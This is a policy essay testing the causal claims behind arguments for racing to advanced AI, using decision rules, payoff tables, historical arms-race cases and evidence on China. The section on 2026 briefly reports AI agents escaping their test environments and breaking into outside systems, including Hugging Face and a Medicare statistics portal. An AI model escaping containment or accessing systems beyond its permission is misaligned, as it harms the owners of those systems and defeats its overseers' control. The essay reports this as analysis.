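# Testing the causal claims behind arguments for racing to advanced AI

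## The argument for racing and the claims it rests on

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), racing means putting the speed of AI development before safety in order to be ahead of a rival. Americans who argue for it are mostly thinking of China, and AI companies are also thinking of each other. Proponents argue that advanced AI will bring great power to whoever has it, that somebody is going to build it, and that it would be a disaster if the wrong people did. A country that slows down to make its systems safer therefore takes a risk too, because a rival may get there first. Governments and military planners reasoned in much the same way about submarines, long-range bombers and the atomic bomb, so people can check several steps of the argument against history.

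### Who makes the argument

For years, talk of an AI race often meant only economic competition. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, dates the rise of the stronger argument to 2024 and credits two essays with spreading it. One was *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, and to deny its adversaries chips. The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot until the adversaries decided that competing was not worth it.

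The other essay, *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the fullest statement of the case, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as a comparison, estimating that the American-led coalition had a technological advantage of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. In the 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might give as large a military advantage as the coalition had. (A lead is the gap in time or capability between the most advanced developer or country and its nearest rival.) He thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI systems speed up the building of their own successors, which is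 called recursive self-improvement. He even expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, including hidden submarines. The rival would then lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead partly so that it has time for safety work. He argues that a two-year lead would let it pause for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control, while a two-month lead would not. He calls hopes for an early safety treaty fanciful, because any signatory could secretly break out and win. In his account, the deal would come later, once everyone can see that the United States will win. China would then accept limits on the spread of the technology in exchange for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference.

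The second Trump administration made the race official policy. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject the idea of an AI race, collects similar statements from both parties. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, used the race as a reason not to regulate AI developers the way Europe does. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that a country behind on AI would be behind in everything else.

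Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the trade-off bluntly in the Department of War (2026) strategy on AI, a memorandum he signed on January 9. He told senior officials that "speed wins" and that they had to regard moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means the fit between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. He was writing about the armed forces' use of AI, and the line does not by itself bear on how fast companies should train new models. He wanted the newest models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers", and created a board that could waive any requirement that does not come from statute. In a speech on the same strategy, which Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* covers,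 he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". He did not estimate either of the risks he compared.

Companies are more guarded. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, up from what it described as at least several months. It wrote that such a lead would deter aggression, give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, and help safety talks. But the paper does not recommend cutting safety. Anthropic would get the lead by denying China compute (the chips and processing capacity used to train and run models) and by stopping Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing.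 It also disliked the word "race", since there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that a lead is valuable, but the further claim that a lead is worth sacrificing safety for needs a separate defence.

OpenAI's safety rules contain a narrower form of that step. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep the more protective safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI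 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But on September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the company's newest model by the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the clause was apparently in force then, though it may not outlast the rewrite.

The argument is also used against proposals to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed while continuing to build and use AI. Leavy objected the same month, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), that the plan would help Beijing.

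### "Win" and "do not lose"

Advocates of racing make two versions of the argument. Some make the "win" version, that American superiority will let the United States shape the world. It appears in the Action Plan, which aims for dominance, in Amodei's stick and carrot approach of 2024, and in the better of Anthropic's two futures for 2028. Others make the "do not lose" version, which is only that a rival's superiority would be dangerous, as Vance did when he spoke of enslavement. Aschenbrenner uses both. He wants America to write the rules, and he also fears a dictator with a robot army and police, whom no coup or rebellion could remove.

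Two countries staying roughly level would satisfy the "do not lose" version of the argument but not the "win" version. Someone who holds only the "do not lose" version can therefore consistently favour caution, and can use for safety any lead beyond what is needed to avoid losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and, a sentence later, that developers need to slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) similarly describes countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems and proposes shared safety standards.

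One reply follows from Aschenbrenner's premises. If a lead of a few months is enough to dominate everyone else, a draw cannot last, because whoever gets ahead first will end it, and the only way not to lose would be to win. The two versions therefore differ only if short leads are not decisive, and much of what follows from "do not lose" depends on that.

### Six claims

People who promise results from a lead often conflate different results, so some terms need defining. Coercion means using threats to get another state to act as you wish. It includes deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a rival from doing something it has not yet done, such as warning China that an attack on Taiwan would bring war. Compellence is a threat meant to make a rival change what it is already doing or give up what it holds, such as threatening China until it closes its AI laboratories.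 Leverage is the ability to obtain concessions because of something one has or can withhold, such as chips. It is broader than deterrence or compellence because it needs no threat of force. An assurance is a promise that a target that complies will not suffer punishment or further pressure, such as Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. It means an advantage large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him. An advantage can be enough to win a war at heavy cost and still fall well short of this.

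With these terms the argument breaks into six claims about cause and effect, in the order in which a proponent needs them.

| Claim | "Win" | "Do not lose" |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is racing | Needed to justify haste, since otherwise a careful leader wins anyway | Needed |
| Cutting safety gives a lasting lead | Needed | Needed in a weaker form: haste must stop the rival from getting a lasting lead |
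| The lead is decisive | Needed for our lead | Needed for the rival's lead, though a lesser advantage might do enough harm |
| The lead yields compliance | Needed | Not needed for our lead |
| The lead brings safety agreements | Needed if the lead is supposed to make AI safer | Not needed |
| The lead deters the rival and does not provoke it | Needed | Needed in a weaker form: the race itself must not bring on an attack |

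"Do not lose" is clearly a less demanding goal, but the historical record on coercion still bears on it. If strong states have seldom gained much by threatening weaker ones, American superiority is less likely to make Beijing comply, and Washington has somewhat less to fear from Chinese superiority. That record would not ease concern about harms that need no foreign government's compliance, such as two on Anthropic's list: a regime repressing its own citizens and hackers penetrating other countries' infrastructure.

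Mateusz divides the case differently, into four theses: that AI capable of giving a decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to get it first, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is the best course even given how rivals would react. The second thesis is partly a value judgment, which historical evidence cannot settle. The other three rest on claims like those in the table. Mateusz objects that people usually debate only the last thesis and take the others for granted.

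### When cutting safety pays

Even if all six claims hold to some degree, cutting safety is worth it only if the gain exceeds the added danger.

Let r be the chance of a catastrophe, such as the loss of control over an AI system, and let w be the chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. Let W, L and C be the values of winning, losing and catastrophe. Before any cut in safety, the expected value of the whole venture is

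(1 − r) × [wW + (1 − w)L] + rC.

The cut raises the chance of winning by Δw and the chance of catastrophe by Δr. Putting r + Δr and w + Δw into the same expression and subtracting the original leaves a rule. Cutting safety pays only if

(1 − r − Δr) × Δw × (W − L) > Δr × [wW + (1 − w)L − C].

The left side is the extra chance of winning times the difference in value between winning and losing, discounted by the chance that a catastrophe makes it irrelevant who wins. The right side is the extra risk of catastrophe times the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy.

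This example uses w = 0.7, r = 0.05, Δw = 0.1 and Δr = 0.02, with W = 1 and C = 0 to fix the scale. If losing is worth L = 0.6, the left side is 0.93 × 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.037, and the right side is 0.02 × 0.88, or about 0.018, so racing is the better choice. If losing is worth 0.9, the left side is about 0.009 and the right side about 0.019, so racing is the worse choice. The answer changes at about L = 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

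The example shows how much depends on L, the value assigned to coming second. Two people who agree about every technical risk can still disagree about racing if one thinks coming second would be like having the world's second-largest economy and the other expects the permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner describes. If L = 0, meaning that coming second is as bad as the catastrophe, the same ten-point gain in the chance of winning would justify almost 12 percentage points of added risk. If L = 0.6, it would justify about 4.

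Each of the six claims affects a term of the rule. If the rival is not racing, or if leads do not last, Δw is small. If the lead is not decisive and brings no compliance, W − L shrinks. Safety agreements would lower r, and a lead that provokes an attack would raise it, since a great-power war counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's clause says an adjustment must not meaningfully raise overall risk, which amounts to requiring that Δr be close to zero. The right side of the rule is then close to zero too, and almost any competitive gain is enough to satisfy the rule. The difficulty is that the company judges its own Δr.

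Proponents of racing can fairly object that r may depend on who gets there first. If the rival is more reckless, our being first makes the world safer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if we are first and 12% if the rival is. With a 70% chance of being first (treating w, loosely, as that chance), the total risk is 5%, as before. If a cut in safety raises our own figure to 4.5% and our chance of being first to 80%, the total becomes 6%, so Δr is 0.01. It would have been 0.02 if both builders had started at 5% and the cut had raised our own risk by the same amount. With the smaller Δr, the cut almost breaks even when L = 0.9.

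Anthropic offers some evidence that the gap is real. It reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that in a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence is about misuse by customers, and it bears less directly on whether a laboratory would lose control of its own systems. The benefit of being first also comes from being the more careful builder, so every cut in safety reduces that benefit.

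The rule leaves out the rival's response. If China speeds up in response to the United States, w moves back towards 0.7 while the extra risk stays, and both sides are worse off than if neither had sped up. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race already has this effect. They describe it as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. In the worst case, one state launches a preventive attack to stop its rival from gaining a future advantage. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger in a footnote, where he expects a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's AI computing clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead.

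### What history can test

The historical record can provide some evidence about the causal claims in three ways, but it contains no superintelligence and cannot supply a value for W or C.

The simplest way to test these claims is with base rates, the share of past cases in which a claim held. Examples are how often a state with a new weapon still led ten years later, or how often a compellent threat worked. It is hard to decide which cases to count. Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread quickly because knowledge of it, like other knowledge, spreads through papers and departing staff. A reader who thinks AI is more like stealth aircraft, where leads have lasted decades, will choose different cases and get a different rate.

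Close study of single cases helps identify causes. If a government gave way after a threat, historians may be able to learn from its archives whether the threat moved it or whether it had already decided to give way for domestic reasons. A count of successful threats would include both cases. The third way is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had one thing been different, such as how soon the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb if the United States had not done so first. Nobody can observe the answer, and such estimates are most trustworthy when the imagined change is small and there is good evidence of how people were making decisions at the time.

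All three methods are open to selection effects, distortions that arise because the cases we can observe are not a random sample. Threats are the standard example. Suppose a stronger and a weaker state have 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the weaker state anticipates a threat and gives way before the stronger state makes one. The other 40 lead to open threats, of which 12 succeed. A historian who collects threats will find a success rate of 30%, although the stronger state got its way in 72 of the 100 disputes. If leaders make threats only where they expect them to work, however, the record can instead overstate how effective threats are.

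The distortion cannot be corrected for catastrophes. If a nuclear war had ended civilisation in the 1960s, nobody would now be compiling statistics on arms races, so the fact that every recorded race left survivors is weak evidence that races are survivable. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to race, thinks that surviving the Cold War took too much luck.

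## Whether the rival is really racing

People who want to race usually assume that the rival will build advanced AI as fast as it can, whatever anyone else does. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* of often hearing that America cannot slow down because China won't. Thompson noticed that people who defended America's strategy this way often began by admitting they were not experts on China.

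The argument for racing depends on two claims, that the rival is racing now and that it would continue if we held back. The evidence on these claims varied across four twentieth-century cases in which people eventually learned what a feared rival had been doing.

### Four feared rivals

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. According to an article in the New York Review of Books, nuclear fission was a German discovery, following experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in December 1938, and the Allies also had worrying evidence about German heavy water, which is useful in reactors.

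By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never built an industrial programme like the American Manhattan Project. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans designed their bombs, opened the following spring, so the Manhattan Project had no serious German competitor for most of its life. British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, the Federation of American Scientists (1994) wrote, but they made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. Proof came in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, when the Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers who followed the invading armies, found German documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission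 seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, on those documents.

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after that fear had faded. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In an interview reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he said that he kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut, and that he resigned when he learned they had given up on a bomb long before. Few followed him. CERN Courier describes a laboratory racing against the clock in 1944, where hardly anyone asked whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and people knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

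The Germans did not know they had a rival to race. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten captured physicists who thought they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. Like the Federation, some historians credit German scientists with quietly playing down the bomb to keep it from Hitler. Bernstein and Cassidy regard the captives' version of that story as self-serving and say it arose in the days after the news of Hiroshima.

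The American hydrogen bomb is a harder case, because the rival really was working on one. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme to build the much more powerful "superbomb". They thought American atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet superbomb. President Truman went ahead anyway on January 31, 1950, reportedly after asking whether the Russians could build one and hearing that they could. The United States tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true superbomb, at 1.6 megatons.

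Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Advisors* (1976) what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. Even in York's pessimistic scenario, where the Soviet schedule stayed the same and the Americans started in earnest only after the Soviet test of August 1953, the United States would have had a superbomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union or a little later. In the meantime it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design that didn't use fusion. York concluded that the United States would have lost little by waiting and might have had a chance to avoid the weapon altogether.

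Later evidence weakens the hope that American restraint could have prevented a hydrogen bomb race. Soviet physicists had started on their first design by 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, who was among them, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. York's estimate of what the United States would have lost by waiting still holds, because it does not depend on Soviet restraint. It does depend on the rival's progress being visible, as a nuclear test is, and on the side that waited being able to catch up within a couple of years. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement inside a closed laboratory will doubt that either condition holds for AI.

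The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead over the United States, was mostly imaginary. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. Over the next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number of operational launch pads was nearer four, and the United States was ahead. The agencies had assumed that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could, but Khrushchev preferred to bluff.

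The Soviet biological weapons programme is a much better example for advocates of racing. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. Many American officials thought the weapons had little military value and the Soviets had little reason to cheat. Soviet leaders expanded the programme soon after signing and hid much of it in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned of the programme for certain only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted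 the programme in 1992.

American restraint did not stop this race, and a treaty did not reveal it for 17 years. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a sham. Even so, Soviet leaders are not known to have gained anything from their lead. They could not threaten anyone with weapons they denied having, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Falling behind did the United States little harm, but it might do more with a technology that also drives economic growth.

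Four famous cases do not give a base rate, and not all the errors were overestimates of the rival. Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence, notes that the Soviet atomic bomb arrived almost four years before American officials expected it, although American intelligence had judged the German programme correctly in 1944.

### How a belief in a race can start one

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis worked out its conditions in 1978. A state that cannot see another's intentions prepares for the worst, and when the other does the same, the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. A race can begin this way even if neither state wants one. According to Jervis, the dilemma is at its worst when defensive and offensive measures look alike and when striking first gives an advantage. AI fits both conditions, since the same data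 centre can serve a hospital or an air force, and people who believe AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage believe that moving first brings an enormous benefit.

After the missile gap, the United States kept expanding its missile force even though satellite images had shown that it was ahead. The Soviet Union built up in turn and passed the American number of intercontinental missiles around 1970. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction and how much would have happened anyway.

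Computer chips give a current example. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American export controls of October 2022 partly to fears that China would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that these controls and earlier ones against the Chinese company Huawei pushed China's chip programme "into high gear". Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, while the American company Nvidia had 90% or more before 2023. Chan also compares the Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, and someone could quote that as proof of a race without mentioning the controls that set the effort off.

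China's chip programme predates the controls. In 2014 China set the goal of leading in all major parts of the industry by 2030, and Chan claims that the controls made the effort faster and broader. The controls also slowed Chinese AI laboratories in the short run, which was their purpose. So the chip case shows that a rival responded, but not that the response outweighed the delay.

The mechanism explains only races between states that mainly want to be safe. Restraint will not calm a rival that wants to dominate or that cannot believe anyone would hold back, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

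### When holding back is the better choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the dispute in four payoff tables. They start from the view of people who favour racing and change the numbers as they argue against it. The table below combines the four and shows one side's payoffs. The other side's are the mirror image.

| What happens | The case for racing | Racing is riskier | A lead is worth less | Cooperation pays |
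|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| We race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Our best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Race | Either | Hold back |
| Our best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Race | Race |

The first column of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because haste raises several independent risks of catastrophe and leaves less time for safety research. This does not change either side's best choice. Next they lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still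 never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious player would still race. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side's best choice is to do what the other does, only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

A defender of racing can object that this last change assumes much of what is in dispute, since the extra value depends on agreements that both sides can check and enforce. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also weaken their own case by keeping the payoff for being left behind at 0 throughout. If a lead is worth less to the leader, being left behind should also hurt less. If that payoff were above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that is certain to race. They mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would further strengthen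 the case for holding back, but they leave this out of the tables.

The tables also treat the two choices as independent. Suppose that the rival races with probability p if we hold back and with probability q if we race. With the payoffs in the "Racing is riskier" column, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) and racing is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. Holding back is therefore better whenever

q − p > 1/3.

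Restraint can be the better choice even in this prisoner's dilemma. If our racing raises the chance that the rival races from 40% to 80%, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. If the rival is 80% likely to race whatever we do, holding back is worth only 0.6, and racing is still worth 1.6. In the stag hunt, when p and q are equal, holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so these numbers only illustrate that the choice can depend as much on how far the rival responds to us as on how likely it is to race.

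Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state's racing makes its rival much more likely to race. They argue that racing convinces the rival it must race to be safe, while a state that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence to discourage its rival from racing. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever the other state does, since they consider that case unrealistic. The hydrogen bomb came close to being such a case if Sakharov was right that Stalin would have pursued it even if the United States had held back.

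Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also prefers the stag hunt, but in his version the United States chases the stag, superintelligence, on its own while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to use. He adds that the real game has many rounds in which each side can see what the other does, so both should start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. That strategy has a good record in repeated games, although it is not best against every opponent. It also depends on there being later rounds, and anyone who believes that the first to build superintelligence wins for good believes there may not be any. This disagreement about strategy therefore depends on the disagreement about whether a lead is decisive.

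### What China is doing

Claims that China is racing have gone beyond the evidence before. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

China's government plans from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern AI adoption. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for putting AI into its industries. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counts 52 mentions of AI in that plan, five times as many as half a decade earlier, and describes a goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. China wants to be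 powerful in AI, though the two governments differ over how to get there. VandeHei thinks both expect the country with the most powerful AI to win the coming decades.

Spending and chip policy also suggest that China is not racing to AGI. Chan compares the $53 billion or more that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. But low spending is ambiguous evidence, because Chinese companies also lack capital and access to the best chips. The government's own choices are better evidence of its aims. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes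 central control over where companies put data centres, but as part of a strategy of making models cheap enough to spread abroad. Graylin reports that after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, China required its companies to get approval before buying any. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to do that unless it cared more about a domestic chip industry that could support a longer race.

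China's AI laboratories are more ambitious than the state. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Thompson interviewed, calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Later evidence favors his view. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Reuters, in a Taipei Times article (2025), also found military institutes seeking Nvidia chips and working on AI for battlefield decisions, though it could not establish whether all the products existed.

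Concern about safety has grown at the same time. In autumn 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts understand the risks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the next version, from September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI might develop its own goals in an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Company practice lags behind these statements. Only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer, according to an analysis Thorbecke cites. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report on its newest model that includes outside tests of extreme risks,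 and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control.

On one reading of this evidence, China's government treats AI like electricity, and the country has a few ambitious companies that cannot afford a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support this view by pointing to open models, the movement of talent between countries and the small amount of government money for frontier AI. On the other reading, China is racing as fast as its chips allow. Its published plans would then be weak evidence of its intentions, as the Soviet signature on the biological weapons treaty was, and its leaders could change course as soon as they came to believe in AGI. The first reading fits the government's behaviour better, mainly because of what it has failed to do with computing power, which is harder to hide than a biological laboratory. The case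 for that reading has weakened during 2026, as the companies have become more open about their aims and Alibaba has kept its most powerful new model closed.

Neither reading supports the claim that China will race whatever America does. The clearest case of China hurrying is its chip programme, which sped up in response to American policy. Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work in alignment and security, and Chan describes them training models on the outputs of more advanced American ones. These companies are several months behind, and if the leaders slowed down, they would have less to build on but more time to catch up.

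## Whether cutting safety produces a lead that lasts

Even if China is racing, or soon will be, cutting safety work in response helps a country only if the cuts make it faster and the resulting lead lasts long enough to be useful. Advocates of racing tend to assume that the cuts speed up development, since testing takes time and a developer that skips it ought to finish sooner.

### A model of the race

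*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds a simple model on that assumption, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each team has a capability, c, the speed at which it would develop AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. At s = 1 a disaster is impossible, and at s = 0 it is certain. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. If e is 0.4, the team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. The value of coming second is therefore 1 − e, which was L in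 the rule for when cutting safety is worthwhile.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.5s. It therefore prefers to win whenever s is above 0.4, and the leader, knowing this, goes no higher than 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

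Cutting safety leaves both teams worse off here. The more capable team wins, as it would have if both had chosen full safety, but its expected payoff is 0.4 instead of 1. The other team's expected payoff is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

An advocate of racing will answer that a leader that is careful alone will lose, and in the model a leader that insists on full safety does lose. How much this hurts the leader depends partly on the size of the lead. If the other team knows that the leader will insist on full safety, it can win with a safety level of nearly 0.8. The leader can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, the same as from racing. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader can expect 0.2 from racing and 0.45 from insisting on full safety. But insisting on full safety works only against a rival that takes as much care as it can while still winning. A reckless rival would win and take no more care than before.

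More teams make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best and second-best teams tends to shrink as teams are added. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum equal to the enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information also raises the risk, which *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising in its abstract. If two teams in the same setting know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, solving the model gives a risk of 50%. Once they know everyone's capability, the weaker team sees that it can win only by taking more risk, and the stronger team has to cut safety to stay ahead.

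The leader can be safer when losing is less painful. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half to causes that both teams value as highly as their own success, enmity falls by half, and the leader in the two-team example can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more recent and bleaker model, in which a bigger possible catastrophe does not slow the race at all. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the shared disaster whether or not it holds back, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

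### What carelessness cost in 2026

In these models, a disaster happens once, at the end of the race, but the accidents of 2026 happened during it. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also got into other systems, including a non-public portal for Medicare statistics and a parks app in New South Wales, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. A second pause, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also cancelled a release at the end of September. Parrack estimates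 the total delay, including failed training runs, at weeks to months.

So a developer can lose speed by cutting safety. Suppose that skipping some containment work saves two weeks a year but raises the chance of a six-week shutdown that year by 40 percentage points. The expected loss is 2.4 weeks, so the cut slows the developer down. If the chance rises by only 20 points, the expected loss is 1.2 weeks, and the cut saves time overall. Nobody has measured the real figures. The evidence comes mostly from one company, OpenAI, and nobody knows how much time it would have spent preventing the incidents. Greater care might not have prevented all of them, since Amodei reports milder incidents of the same kind across the industry, including at Anthropic. Still, the cases count against the assumption that every hour taken from safety is an hour gained in the race.

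### Slowing down without falling behind

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, goes further and argues that the United States could deliberately slow down and still stay ahead. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage is in compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China and a lead of several years, while its lead in research is only a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Researchers can use extra compute to run more experiments at once and to run more AI systems as researchers, but they cannot split research perfectly into parallel pieces. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally capable.

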